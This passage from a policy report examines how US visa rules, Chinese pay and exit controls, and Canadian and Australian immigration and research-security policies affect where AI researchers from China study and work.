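Of the 100 researchers from China whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed, 87 were still at American institutions after six years. One explanation for why so many stayed despite American rules is that most of the rules apply to people who are arriving or changing visas. A professor with permanent residence needs no H-1B and pays no fee. Someone with a job, a house and children at school also has much more to lose by leaving than a student in Beijing has by accepting a place in Singapore.

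The follow-up is also too small to rule out a moderate effect. Flynn and colleagues found that worsening relations reduced the stay rate among new graduates by 3.6 points. A sample of 100 could not reliably detect a drop of that size, so the two findings can both be true.

New students and recent graduates seem to respond differently, but this depends on the measure. The declines in enrolment and in graduates staying were almost identical in percentage points. But the United States lost 15 percent of the new students it would otherwise have had, compared with 4 percent of the graduates. This proportion is the better measure for a university estimating how many students it will lose. Neither figure covers researchers who settled long ago.

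Recent rules may have larger effects than the older ones. Most authors in the 2025 NeurIPS data chose where to study before Trump's second term, and Flynn and colleagues' data end in 2019. No study here measures what the 2020 proclamation, the visa revocations or the H-1B fees did to AI researchers.

### What data from 2027 onward could decide

The earliest evidence will come from university records of how many Chinese citizens applied for American doctorates in computer science, received offers, accepted them and obtained visas each year since 2024. A fall in applications would mean people were ruling out the United States before applying. If applications held steady but more admitted students failed to get visas, the rules would be the more likely cause.

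Researchers can then use the NeurIPS conferences of 2027 to 2030 to see where the missing students went. Authors enter dated career histories on OpenReview, so researchers could group people from China by the year they began their doctorates and compare those who started in 2021 to 2024 with those who started later. If the American share falls and the shares of Canada, Britain and Singapore rise, American barriers have probably diverted students to those countries. If only China's share rises, American barriers may still have contributed, but third countries are not benefiting. Students from India would be a useful comparison group, because they face the same H-1B fees but not the rules aimed at China.

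If it takes effect, the proposed fee would also create a natural experiment, because it would apply to most company jobs but not to university posts. If visa costs affect where graduates work, those from China should shift from American companies to American universities or foreign employers, with no similar shift among American citizens with the same degrees.

Finding out whether settled researchers are leaving requires a larger follow-up study. About 1,250 researchers from China in the 2025 NeurIPS sample worked in the United States. Tracing all of them again in 2028 or later would give a stay rate accurate to about two percentage points, enough to detect a drop as large as the one Flynn and colleagues found among new graduates.

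## What China offers its researchers and how it limits their departure

Some researchers from China turn down good jobs in California that come with secure visas, which American barriers cannot explain. People who think China is now the more attractive choice point to what it offers these researchers, including work on frontier models, high pay and faster promotion. Since early 2026, however, Chinese officials have reportedly required some AI staff to get permission before travelling abroad. Unless researchers are free to leave, a high retention rate does not show that they prefer China.

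### Frontier work and pay

Several Chinese companies now train large models close to the frontier, which is the biggest change for researchers who want to do this work. The Straits Times reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, ranked alongside the flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Such jobs are still scarce. Fewer teams now attempt pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. A recruiter interviewed for ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) estimates that only about a dozen Chinese companies can sustain heavy spending on it.

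The companies that remain pay very well. Recruiters say that core specialists with three to five years' experience at DeepSeek, Moonshot or Seed, ByteDance's model-building team, routinely receive 10 million yuan ($1.39 million) or more a year in cash and shares. A rival has to offer at least 20 million yuan to tempt a senior DeepSeek researcher. Pay rose sharply in late 2025, after a large technology company tried to poach engineers from leading start-ups by offering to triple their salaries. Small start-ups used to make up for lower cash pay with shares, but some now match the cash pay of large companies and offer shares as well.

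These figures describe the top of the market, because recruiters deal mostly with people several companies want to hire. Shares in a private start-up are also hard to value, since holders may have to wait years to sell them.

Damien Ma, who co-wrote the Carnegie Endowment's 2026 count, says that pay at companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot is now "pretty comparable" to pay in Silicon Valley, according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). The highest American offers are much larger. Toby Walsh, an AI expert at the University of New South Wales, describes American salaries "in the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars" in ACS's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. An offer of $50 million would be about 18 times what it reportedly takes to tempt a senior DeepSeek researcher. Neither Ma nor the recruiters account for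 tax, housing or other living costs, so their claims do not show where a researcher would have more money to spend.

Even roughly equal pay would matter to most of the people these companies want, because the Chinese doctoral students in the 2013 experiment tended to stay in the United States mainly for higher salaries.

### Promotion, family and state recruitment

Besides money, universities can offer researchers the chance to lead projects. South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) reports that dozens of scientists and other experts left the United States and Britain for China in the first half of 2026. Their reasons included a lack of funding and few chances for Chinese academics to lead projects in the West.

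Jiang Jianfeng, a chip scientist who moved from MIT to Peking University, became a doctoral supervisor within 18 months, a step that takes most academics eight to ten years after their doctorate. Jiang called going home a "natural choice". Ling Haibin, an AI scientist who created the first plant identification app for mobile phones, left Stony Brook University in New York for a full-time post at Westlake University in Hangzhou. Both examples come from a newspaper's list of ten people, chosen because readers had liked their stories, and most of the ten do not work in AI. The list illustrates why people go back, but it does not show how many do or which reason is most common.

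Family was almost as important as work to the doctoral graduates who told CSET why they had left the United States. Family ties give Chinese employers an advantage that a foreign laboratory can only partly match, for example by helping a partner find a job.

China's national and local governments also run programmes to recruit scientists from abroad. The best known is the Thousand Talents Plan, which began in 2008. It is hard to say how well these programmes work, especially for AI. SCCEI's research brief on elite Chinese scientists reports far more of them returning in 2022 than in 2004, but Chinese universities, research budgets and salaries also grew over that period. Some grant recipients would have returned without the money. A fair test would compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, and count how many in each group moved to China.

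The programmes probably matter more to universities than to frontier developers, which can afford to recruit people themselves. Many DeepSeek researchers had never worked or studied outside China, so they were not hired through the programmes.

### Two researchers who went to Chinese companies

Yang Zhilin had many options when he finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2019. He had completed it in four years, about two fewer than usual, and had interned at Google and Meta.

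Yang's supervisor later said that Yang would have regretted not trying to start a company, but Yang has since become famous, and this account may have been influenced by hindsight. If Yang returned in 2019, as Wu reports, he did so before ChatGPT existed and several years before Chinese start-ups began paying engineers 10 million yuan. His career shows that an ambitious founder could prefer China even then, so it can't be used to measure how much China's appeal has grown since.

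Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI for Tencent (and is not the physicist of the same name who left Anthropic), joined a large company instead of founding one. In late July 2026, Tencent merged its language-model unit with the one building multimodal models, which also handle images or sound, and put Yao in charge of the new department. Few researchers anywhere direct all the work on general-purpose models at a company of that size. But the job title does not show why Yao moved, and Yao's own explanation would be much better evidence.

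### Drawbacks of working in China

Several senior people left Tencent after the merger. Pang Tianyu, a chief research scientist, resigned in November, less than nine months after joining. The former head of the multimodal department also began to leave.

Such turnover is common. ChinaTechNews reports that more than 100 senior engineers and executives left China's leading internet companies within a year. Nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's Seed team alone, and about 30 of them went to Tencent. Some left to start companies. Others left because large companies have absorbed small independent research teams into their main businesses and increasingly expect technical work to produce revenue.

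Companies have also become harder to join. They now mainly recruit graduates of top universities who went straight to a leading laboratory and have completed whole projects under commercial pressure. A capable but less well-known researcher in the United States could find far fewer openings in China than they might expect from the reported pay packages.

Limited access to advanced chips is another problem, because researchers with fewer chips must run smaller experiments or wait longer for results. The United States restricts sales of processors to China, and President Trump has said that Beijing refused to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 chip because it wanted them to develop their own. Alibaba and Huawei are both doing so. Chinese technology companies also have a reputation for long hours, which employees call "996", meaning 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week.

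### What the published rules allow

Researchers who dislike these conditions can change employers within China, but leaving the country may now be harder. On July 31, 2026, the State Council, China's cabinet, published a regulation on exit and entry that took effect on September 15. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) calls the measures "sweeping travel restrictions".

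The technology provision in Article 4 allows the commerce ministry and other departments to stop a Chinese citizen from leaving only if the person has violated export controls, rules on technology transfer or similar regulations, and the violation could endanger China's industrial or technological security, according to Sinocism's translation of the *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). In *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841*, a commentary for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, Song and Guan (2026) conclude that officials cannot use the article against someone solely because of that person's job or employer, and that the regulation creates no general system of exit approval.

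CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that follows export controls, reads Article 4 more broadly. Its note *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026) says the article provides a clear legal basis for bans wherever national security may be at risk, not only where someone has broken a particular rule. The wording favours Song and Guan's reading, because it makes a violation a condition. But the disagreement may have little practical effect, because a law in force since 2013 already lets State Council departments stop anyone whose departure they believe may endanger national security or interests, without requiring a violation.

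AI researchers could also break the technology rules more easily than they might expect. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether remote access, cloud storage or even a conversation could transfer controlled technology abroad. They also recommend a legal review before an employee joins a foreign competitor. The United States has a similar rule, which treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export. In both countries, a researcher's knowledge can be a reason to restrict where they work.

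Officials must normally give a person written reasons for an exit ban and explain how to challenge it. They can withhold this information if giving it could affect national security or a criminal investigation, so some people might learn of a ban only at the airport. Article 4 sets bans for document fraud or for offences committed abroad at six months to three years, but sets no maximum for bans over technology.

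### What journalists have reported

Press reports describe controls that go further than Article 4 because they apply to people who have broken no rule. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that some people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval before travelling abroad. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters wrote in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the report.

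China has for years held the passports of some academics, public employees and executives of state-owned companies, according to *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026). The focus on AI and private companies was new. Officials reportedly choose people by the importance of their work and not by seniority alone, so a young engineer could need permission to travel while an older manager did not. The authorities also reportedly barred founders of the start-up Manus from leaving the country after Meta agreed to buy it.

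Some employers reportedly help enforce the controls. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that companies have asked leading engineers and researchers to hand over their passports, a practice that began at DeepSeek. Song and Guan, writing about public officials, distinguish an employer's custody of passports from a formal exit ban, which border officers enforce. Although the two differ in law, an employee without a passport cannot board an international flight.

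In September, Bloomberg reported that the controls now extended to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, who need approval even for short trips abroad. 黃 (2026) summarises the report in *怕都跑去美國？* for the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk. It is unclear whether the requirement covers the families of everyone on the list. Article 4 mentions only the person who broke the rules, so the requirement must rest on another legal provision or on informal pressure. Its purpose is presumably to make executives who go abroad less likely to stay there.

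### How much of the rise in retention controls could explain

The reported controls on private companies came too late to explain much of the rise in retention from 57 percent in 2022 to 69 percent in 2025. The 2025 figure covers authors at a conference held that December, while Bloomberg's sources say the controls began at the beginning of 2026. The new regulation took effect after that.

Older restrictions on academics and state employees could have kept some people in China. But because these restrictions existed long before 2025, they could explain an increase only if officials had made them stricter or applied them to more people. They also affected people who already had jobs, whereas most researchers who leave China are students when they first go.

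The size of the increase makes it even less likely that controls had a large effect. The rise of twelve percentage points represents about 700 of the 5,903 researchers from China in the 2025 sample. To account for a tenth of it, controls would have had to keep about 70 of these researchers from working abroad. Better jobs at home, the pandemic and American visa policy more plausibly explain most of the increase.

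DeepSeek's core researchers rarely leave, even for Chinese competitors, according to the recruiter whom ChinaTechNews cites. This is a small piece of evidence that they stay partly by choice, because travel controls don't stop anyone from moving to another company in Beijing. Pay, interesting work or loyalty must explain at least some of this stability.

From 2026 onward, exit controls could raise the retention rate by keeping researchers in China, or lower it by discouraging those abroad from returning. Walsh says China has done a "very good job" of attracting AI researchers home, "but it now seems these might be one way journeys". InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) relays Bloomberg's warning that people with international ambitions may have to decide early in their careers whether to stay in China or leave. Someone who fears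 future restrictions has a reason to leave while still a student. Ma said in an interview quoted by Nusca that "carrots are more important than sticks" in keeping talent.

If officials restrict the researchers whose work matters most, the risk is greatest for the people China most wants. A returnee may lose the freedom to leave if their start-up succeeds, though they would probably keep it if the company failed. Yang Zhilin had no reason to expect this when he chose between Apple and his own company, but a graduate with the same ambition today does.

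Controls on leaving and better jobs would both reduce departures from China, so departures alone cannot show which is keeping people there. Returns should help distinguish them, because better jobs would draw more people back, while fear of being unable to leave again would deter them. American policy also affects returns, so the most useful comparison is between people returning to private AI companies, where the controls are new, and people returning to universities, where they are old. If returns to companies fell relative to returns to universities even though company pay had risen, the controls would be the most likely reason.

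Conference attendance could provide earlier evidence of how widely the controls apply, since even a short trip reportedly needs approval. If researchers at DeepSeek and Alibaba stopped presenting their papers abroad while researchers at Chinese universities continued to attend, the controls would probably be affecting more than a few executives. Their absence would not show that they wanted to emigrate.

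## Canada and Australia

Canada and Australia are a good test of whether open immigration is enough to attract and keep researchers from China. Both countries teach many Chinese students and let selected graduates and skilled workers settle permanently, but neither has a leading frontier AI developer. If visa rules determine where researchers go, both countries should have attracted many of those deterred by American rules. Researchers should train there and then leave if job opportunities matter more.

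Canada and Australia each have a small share of the field. Of about 5,760 lead authors at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, The Economist found 140 working in Canada, 86 in Australia and 1,810 in the United States. That is a little over three per million people in both Canada and Australia, and about five per million in the United States. The count includes authors of every origin, so it does not show how many are from China.

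### What Canada pays for

The Canadian government launched the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy in 2017, after technology and academic leaders warned that American employers were hiring away the country's AI researchers. Its cost has since reached C$568.8 million, according to *Canada may be losing ground in AI research race, analysis suggests* (Hemmadi, 2024). CIFAR, a research organisation in Toronto, leads the strategy.

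Much of the effort goes into research chairs, which give professors long-term funding for research and for training students. CIFAR says the chairs are meant to recruit leading researchers from abroad and keep those already in Canada. The holders work at three institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto.

The chairs probably bring in researchers from China mostly by giving professors secure funding, which lets them take on more doctoral students. Many of the best applicants are from China. But the chair gives only the professor a reason to stay, and students who finish their doctorates can take the best job on offer anywhere.

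In December 2025 Canada announced a much larger recruitment programme for all fields of research, with AI among the priorities. The Government of Canada (2025) plans to spend up to C$1.7 billion over 12 years on more than 1,000 researchers from abroad, including Canadians who want to return.

| Part of the programme | Budget | What each recipient gets |
|---|---|---|
| Research chairs | C$1 billion | C$4 million or C$8 million over eight years |
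| Early-career researchers | C$120 million | C$100,000 a year for six years |
| Laboratories and equipment | C$400 million | Up to C$6 million per chair |
| Doctoral scholarships (up to 600) and postdoctoral awards (up to 400) | C$133.6 million | C$40,000 a year for three years, or C$70,000 a year for two |

C$1 billion would pay for at most 250 chairs, even if each received the smaller amount, and the early-career budget covers about 200 people. Most of the 1,000 recruits must therefore be doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. That suits recruitment from China, because most researchers who leave China first do so for a doctorate. But the awards last only two or three years, which is usually shorter than a doctorate, and none of this money guarantees a job afterwards.

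The larger chair is worth C$1 million a year, or about US$700,000, and has to cover more than the professor's salary. Recruiters say it takes about four times that in pay alone to persuade a senior researcher to leave DeepSeek. Canada is therefore competing for people who want to run a university laboratory, and has little chance of outbidding frontier developers for other researchers.

Hemmadi (2026), in *AI institutes pushed Ottawa for a $434M renewal of AI strategy*, reported in January that the three institutes and CIFAR had asked the government for another C$434 million in AI funding. Part of the money would support new companies. According to paNOW, the institutes argued that Canada spends millions on researchers but does too little for those who leave the laboratory to start a business, so both the inventions and the inventors often go abroad. The institutes had an interest in the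 outcome, but they were admitting that research grants alone do not keep people in Canada.

### Canada's routes for skilled workers

Under the Global Skills Strategy, which began in 2017, the Canadian government also aims to decide many work permit applications from highly skilled workers within two weeks. An American employer that needs an H-1B visa for a new recruit may have to wait months for the lottery and the start of the next fiscal year.

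In July 2023 Canada went further and offered H-1B holders in the United States a permit to work for almost any Canadian employer for up to three years. It capped applications at 10,000 and reached the cap within two days. This response shows that many skilled workers in the United States wanted another option, and it is consistent with the rise in Canadian applications that Brinatti and Guo found after the United States had tightened its rules earlier.

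The number of applications is a poor measure of how many people moved. An engineer in Seattle who feared losing a job could get the permit as insurance and never move to Canada. Measuring the permit's effect on AI would require the Canadian government to publish how many holders arrived, what work they did, where they had studied and how many were still in Canada when their permits expired.

After President Trump imposed the $100,000 fee on some H-1B petitions, Canada promised H-1B holders a second route, an "accelerated pathway", in its 2025 budget. An official budget summary, the Government of Canada's *CIMM* (2025), lists it among measures to attract global talent. When Moving2Canada described the plan, the government had given no start date or conditions, and its annual immigration targets did not include the pathway.

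The same budget reduced the number of foreign students Canada plans to admit, the Deccan Chronicle reported. The government later exempted master's and doctoral students at public universities from the cap, so the cut should fall mainly on undergraduates and college students. Still, students in China who read about the cut may not learn of the exemption before choosing where to apply.

### Canadian research security

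Canada's main research security rule, the Policy on Sensitive Technology Research and Affiliations of Concern, applies to grants. Published in January 2024, it lists about 100 institutions in China, Russia and Iran. A project that aims to advance a sensitive technology, such as AI, cannot receive a federal grant while any of its researchers is affiliated with a listed institution or takes money from one.

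The policy concerns current ties, so graduates of a listed university who have no remaining connection with it can still work on the project. It is narrower than the American proclamation of 2020, which can exclude people because of where they once studied. But it could deter a visiting student enrolled at a listed university, or a professor who holds a second post there.

An applicant's past studies can still affect whether Canada admits them. In *Li v Canada* (December 2023), the Federal Court upheld the refusal of a study permit to a graduate of Beihang University in Beijing who had been accepted for an engineering doctorate at the University of Waterloo. The visa officer thought the Chinese state might pressure him into passing on what he learned. Nobody had shown that he had spied or intended to. The same reasoning could apply to many Chinese students in sensitive fields, although one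 case does not show how often officers use it.

Slow screening can also keep out a student who is eventually approved, because a doctoral place usually has a start date and a supervisor may have to give the money to someone else. How long Chinese AI students wait for security checks is much less clear for Canada than for Australia, where researchers have surveyed the applicants.

### Who leaves Canada

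Hemmadi reports, citing MacroPolo's data, that half of the top AI researchers with a Canadian graduate degree worked in Canada in 2019 and a quarter worked in the United States. In 2022, more of them worked in the United States (43.8 percent) than in Canada (37.5 percent).

Both 2022 percentages could come from a group of as few as 16 people, with six in Canada and seven in the United States. If so, two more people staying in Canada would have brought the Canadian share back to half. The data also combine Canadians with foreigners, so they don't give a separate stay rate for researchers from China.

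MacroPolo also tracked a smaller elite, researchers whose papers were chosen for oral presentation. Canada's share of this group fell from 10 percent in 2019 to 3 percent in 2022. Elissa Strome, who runs the AI strategy at CIFAR, told Hemmadi that the drop mainly reflected the growth in China's share, which rose from almost nothing to 12 percent.

China's rise can explain only a small part of the Canadian decline. If China took 12 percent and every other country lost in proportion, Canada would have fallen from 10 percent to 8.8, and the United States from 65 to 57. The United States did fall to 57 percent, but Canada lost far more than its proportional share. However, so few papers get an oral presentation that several laboratories having a bad year could account for much of Canada's loss.

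Broader studies of graduates in Canada are more reassuring, at least for those outside AI. *Canada isn’t losing as many STEM grads as you think* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that most science and engineering graduates stay in the long term, although the brightest young technology graduates may still be leaving. Foreign graduates are more likely to leave than Canadians, but the gap is narrowing. International students' share of science and engineering graduates rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 28 percent in 2021 (Statistics Canada, 2025).

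The losses are larger in computing. Zachary Spicer of the University of Toronto led a study of 2015 and 2016 graduates of Toronto, Waterloo and the University of British Columbia. Mount Royal University reports that 30 percent of those with degrees in computer science or computer engineering were working abroad, as were two in three of those with degrees in software engineering, and most had gone to the United States. Canada's AI strategy did not exist or had only just begun when they left, so the study shows the problem the strategy was meant to solve but not whether the strategy worked.

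In 2019, 38 percent of Canada's doctoral graduates in all fields were living abroad, 21 percent in the United States and 17 percent elsewhere, according to University Affairs' *Why Canada is losing the next generation of researchers*. The survey behind these figures did not record where graduates came from, so a Chinese graduate who returned to Shanghai and a Canadian who moved to Boston both count as losses, though Canadian visa policy could have affected only the Chinese graduate.

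None of these studies reports separate results for AI graduates in Toronto, Montreal and Edmonton. The differences could be large, because the cities have different employers and many newcomers to Montreal are expected to work in French.

In a survey by the Ottawa Science Policy Network, a student-led group, nearly two-thirds of graduate students thought they were likely to leave Canada, mainly for pay and jobs. Research Money's *“Brain drain” looms of Canada’s best and brightest talent* reports that those who planned to stay cared more about family, friends and partners. The share who expected to leave is much higher than the 38 percent of doctoral graduates who had left in 2019. The two groups differ, but in other surveys of researchers, too, more people plan to move than do.

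Cohen (2026), in *State of AI in Canada*, faults the country for slow progress on computing capacity, frontier models and keeping talent. These problems are probably connected, since anyone who wants to train a frontier model needs an employer with enough compute.

### Guodong Zhang's route through Toronto

*Behind the U.S.-China AI Race* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that Guodong Zhang studied at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou and then at the University of Toronto, and became one of the 12 founding members of the American frontier developer xAI. Zhang oversaw the company's image generation product. Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) reported Zhang's departure that March.

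Canada attracted Zhang, a strong student from China, and trained him well enough to help found a frontier AI developer, but the company was American. A Canadian minister would worry about a career like this, though Canada did at least gain from the research Zhang did in Toronto.

Zhang has not publicly explained whether visas played any part, and founders of famous companies are an unusual group. Still, Zhang's place at a leading Canadian university did not lead to a job in Canada like the one at xAI. As a founder of xAI, Zhang joined a new company with enough money to buy compute on a huge scale. Canada could have offered residence, and perhaps a professorship, but no close equivalent of that job.

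Jimmy Ba, another xAI founder of Chinese descent, also studied and taught at the University of Toronto. Ba earned an undergraduate degree there, so a count that defines researchers' origin by undergraduate country would leave Ba's departure out of the figures for China.

Canadian immigration policy can even help researchers move on to the United States. Statistics Canada points out that the North American trade agreement made it easier for Canadian citizens with science and engineering degrees to work there. The agreement's work visa has no lottery or annual cap for Canadians, and it is exempt from the new H-1B fees. Researchers from China can also use it once they become Canadian citizens. A generous path to citizenship therefore gives them a reason to come to Canada, but a few years later it also removes one of the main obstacles to leaving for the United States.

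### Australia's invitation-only visa

Australia is more selective about the people it recruits directly. In December 2024 it replaced its Global Talent visa with the National Innovation visa, which gives permanent residence from the start. Applicants still need an internationally recognised record of exceptional achievement, but they can now apply only if the government invites them. The Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement, Migration Amendment (National Innovation Visa) Regulations 2024* (2024) calls the programme "small" and "exclusive".

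The new visa also dropped a route through a special envoy of the prime minister. That post had been empty since 2020, and the route had produced fewer than five visas.

To get Australia's National Innovation visa, a researcher first submits an expression of interest, which expires if no invitation comes within two years. If invited, they have 60 days to apply and need an eligible person or organisation to nominate them, as the Australian Government's *Subclass 858* explains. Australia gives first priority to winners of prizes such as the Nobel or the Fields Medal, then to people endorsed by a government agency, and then to people with exceptional skills in critical technologies and a few other industries, according to AHC Lawyers' *Invitation-Only National Innovation Visa (SC 858)* (2024).

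An established AI professor could do well under this system, but someone who has just finished a doctorate in Beijing probably could not. The visa is also little use to a researcher whose American offer expires in a month, because an invitation may take up to two years or never come. It suits a government that wants a few proven people, but one trying to increase the number of researchers from China would need to reach them earlier in their careers.

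Among top AI researchers working in Australia after their graduate studies, seven in ten earned their graduate degree there and about 15 percent earned it in China, according to *In Transit* (Laurenceson, Collinson and colleagues, 2025). Student visas therefore matter far more to Australian AI than the country's visa for exceptional people.

### The critical technology test

Since April 2024, the Australian government can refuse certain visas if it sees an "unreasonable risk of unwanted transfer of critical technology". The rule covers seven kinds of technology, including AI, robotics and quantum technology (Migration Alliance, 2024). Students who want to switch to a research degree in one of these areas need the minister's approval, and the government can cancel a visa if it later sees such a risk.

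The Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement* (2022) said the test would at first apply only to student visas, mainly for postgraduate research in certain technologies. When the government put the test into force, it also covered a dozen other visas. A researcher from China could face it three times: when applying for a student visa for a doctorate, for the temporary visa that lets graduates work, and for permanent residence.

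The Department of Home Affairs' *Critical technology* includes the National Innovation visa in its list, so AI expertise can help someone get an invitation to Australia and then become a reason to refuse the visa. The two policies are compatible because the government may want most AI researchers and fear a few of them, but an applicant cannot know in advance which group officials will put them in.

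Australia judges each applicant separately and has no list of barred institutions, according to Sun, Collinson and colleagues (2026). This is fairer to a graduate whose own work is harmless but whose Chinese university has military links. It also makes decisions harder to predict than in Canada, where a professor can look up whether a partner's university is on Canada's list.

In a few cases that reached Australian courts and tribunals, officials had assessed postgraduate applicants under older rules against spreading weapons of mass destruction. The applicants and their universities said the research topics, which included drone navigation and biomedical research, were civilian or had both civilian and military uses. The government kept the intelligence assessments secret, so outsiders cannot judge whether the refusals were reasonable. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) acknowledges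 that the benefits of screening in general are also hard for outsiders to judge.

The espionage risk is real. In 2023 the head of ASIO, Australia's domestic intelligence agency, disclosed that it had stopped a plot to infiltrate a prestigious institution through a visiting professor whom Chinese intelligence had recruited. But a government cannot work out from one case how many harmless students it should delay to stop the next plot.

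### How long Chinese applicants wait

In August and September 2025, Laurenceson and colleagues at UTS's Australia-China Relations Institute surveyed 371 Chinese citizens who had applied or were applying for study or research visas. At the time, 78 percent were still waiting, 21 percent had their visa and only one person had been refused. Those with a visa had waited a median of six months, and about one in six of them had waited more than a year.

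Successful applicants for student visas waited a median of nine months, compared with four for the temporary visa that many visiting researchers use. Among fields, engineering and technology applicants reported the longest waits, at 8.5 months. Laurenceson and colleagues did not report AI separately, and they stress that the survey cannot show what caused the delays.

The survey probably makes the typical wait look longer than it is, because it reached people through academic networks, and someone stuck in a queue has more reason to answer than someone who got a visa quickly. The official figures make the wait look shorter than it is. In 2023 the government said it finalised nine in ten doctoral visas within four months, but this left out the more difficult applications, and almost one in five prospective doctoral students still waiting had applied at least a year earlier, Times Higher Education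 reported.

Students can lose a doctoral place because of a delay. Phil Honeywood, who heads an association for international education, told Times Higher Education that students might turn down a scholarship in another country while they waited, then learn after 18 months that Australia had refused them. About 60 percent of the people surveyed in 2025 had considered other countries because of the wait, but most still planned to go to Australia. The survey probably missed people who had already given up and accepted a place elsewhere, such as in Singapore.

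Many of those who persist have a particular supervisor in mind. Sun and colleagues interviewed 24 applicants, who often chose Australia because they had already worked with someone there or knew a professor's research. Many of these professors were Chinese Australians. If applicants follow particular supervisors, Australia may also lose some future students when a senior researcher leaves.

Despite the delays, Australia admits more research students from China than it did before the pandemic. Sun and colleagues' figures cover all fields, not just AI.

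| Year | Research-student visas for Chinese citizens | Share of all research-student visas |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 1,550 | 22.7% |
| 2022–23 | 2,650 | 25.6% |
| 2023–24 | 2,563 | 30.8% |
| 2024–25 | 2,337 | 28.0% |

In the first full year of the critical technology test, the number of these visas fell by 9 percent, while the total for all countries hardly changed. Screening may have caused the drop, but the number had already slipped the year before, and a backlog or weaker demand could have had the same effect. The government does not publish the figures by field, so the table cannot show whether AI applicants had more trouble than applicants in other fields.

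Demand from Chinese students in general has weakened more clearly. Their applications for Australian student visas fell by 25 percent in the ten months to April 2026, compared with a year earlier (Collinson 2026). The application fee has nearly tripled since 2024, to A$2,000. Most of these applicants want taught degrees, so the fall is weak evidence about future researchers.

### Who stays in Australia

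MacroPolo's data suggest that 58 percent of top AI researchers with Australian doctorates still work in Australia. According to Collinson, 57 percent of those with Australian doctorates had a first degree from China and 13 percent had one from Australia.

Together these figures imply that between about half and two-thirds of the foreigners stayed. If every Australian stayed, then 45 of the 87 foreigners in every 100 people also stayed, or 52 percent. If no Australian stayed, 67 percent of the foreigners did. For researchers from China alone, the same calculation gives a range from about a quarter to all of them.

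The sample is also tiny. If Australia had the same share of authors in 2022 as The Economist found in 2025, only about 13 of MacroPolo's 867 people worked there. With so few people, the gap between Australia's 58 percent and Canada's 37.5 percent could easily be due to chance.

Wanning Sun, who is interviewing Chinese-background scientists for a study not yet published, says they are leaving Australian universities for China "at all levels", from postdoctoral researchers to senior professors, though she gave no numbers. The organisers of the webinar where she spoke could not persuade any Chinese-background scientists to join the panel. Sun said many such scientists have concluded that any publicity is likely to be bad for them.

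Most of the senior scientists Sun interviewed are citizens or long-standing permanent residents, so an easier visa would not keep them. They accept that sensitive research needs safeguards, but complain that the definition of military usefulness keeps expanding and that universities discourage grant applications, papers and visits that involve China. Visa delays still affect them indirectly, because a professor whose doctoral student arrives 18 months late has nobody to do the laboratory work.

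Such complaints fit the record of public funding. The Australian Research Council funded 166 projects with Chinese partners in 2019 and 84 in 2025, according to UTS:ACRI's *Australia-China education and research ties at a crossroads*. This decline may matter more to researchers from China than to most of their colleagues, since former classmates in China are often the easiest people to work with. Australia also depends heavily on collaboration with China. Half of its most-cited AI papers between 2020 and 2024 had a co-author at a Chinese institution.

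Dacheng Tao's career shows why a single figure for how many researchers stay in a country can be misleading. Tao earned a first degree at the University of Science and Technology of China, then degrees in Hong Kong and London. After posts in Hong Kong and Singapore, Tao spent more than a decade in Australia, first at the University of Technology Sydney and then at the University of Sydney. In 2021 the Chinese company JD.com put Tao in charge of its research academy. Tao later joined Nanyang Technological University in Singapore.

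A count of researchers' moves would have shown Tao as a gain for Australia in 2015 and would show a loss today, but it would leave out the students Tao trained in Sydney, some of whom may still be there. Tao's moves also do not fit the usual assumption in immigration policy that someone arrives, gets permanent residence and settles. Several countries can arrange a visa for a researcher this senior, so the choice is more likely to depend on the job.

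### Visas compared with jobs

| | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Direct recruitment | Funded chairs and awards, fast work permits | Invitation-only permanent visa |
| Research security | Named institutions for grants, individual checks for visas | Individual checks for most research and skilled visas |
| Top AI researchers with a local graduate degree who work there (2022) | 37.5% | 58% |
| Main known destination of those who leave | United States | Unclear, but scientists report moves to China |

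Canada provides stronger evidence than Australia that jobs matter more than visas after the doctorate. Many researchers from China who trained in Canada moved to the United States, even though visas there are harder to get and less secure. Unless they misjudged American visa rules, something about the jobs made up for this, probably pay and the chance to work at a frontier AI developer.

Easier entry may still attract students, even if they later leave. Flynn and colleagues found that other English-speaking countries gained many of the Chinese doctoral students whom America lost in the late 2010s. Canada may well have attracted some of its students because of its visas and then lost them because of its jobs. To see both effects, a government would need to count how many people arrived and how many were still there ten years later.

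Australia is a less direct test because its immigration system is not very open to these researchers. It has one route for a small number of top researchers and a slow one for doctoral students in technical fields. Its distance from the United States may help it keep graduates, but Australian citizens can apply for a US work visa reserved for them, without entering the H-1B lottery. Accounts from scientists who say they are leaving for China suggest that people can have permanent residence and still feel unwelcome at work.

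The pull of China may also explain some of these departures. Across all host countries, The Economist found that 28 percent of researchers from China with foreign graduate degrees had returned by 2025, up from 12 percent in 2019. If Australia lost researchers at about that rate, its research security rules would not be needed to explain the departures. If it lost them much faster than Canada or Britain despite offering similar jobs, the rules would be a more likely cause.

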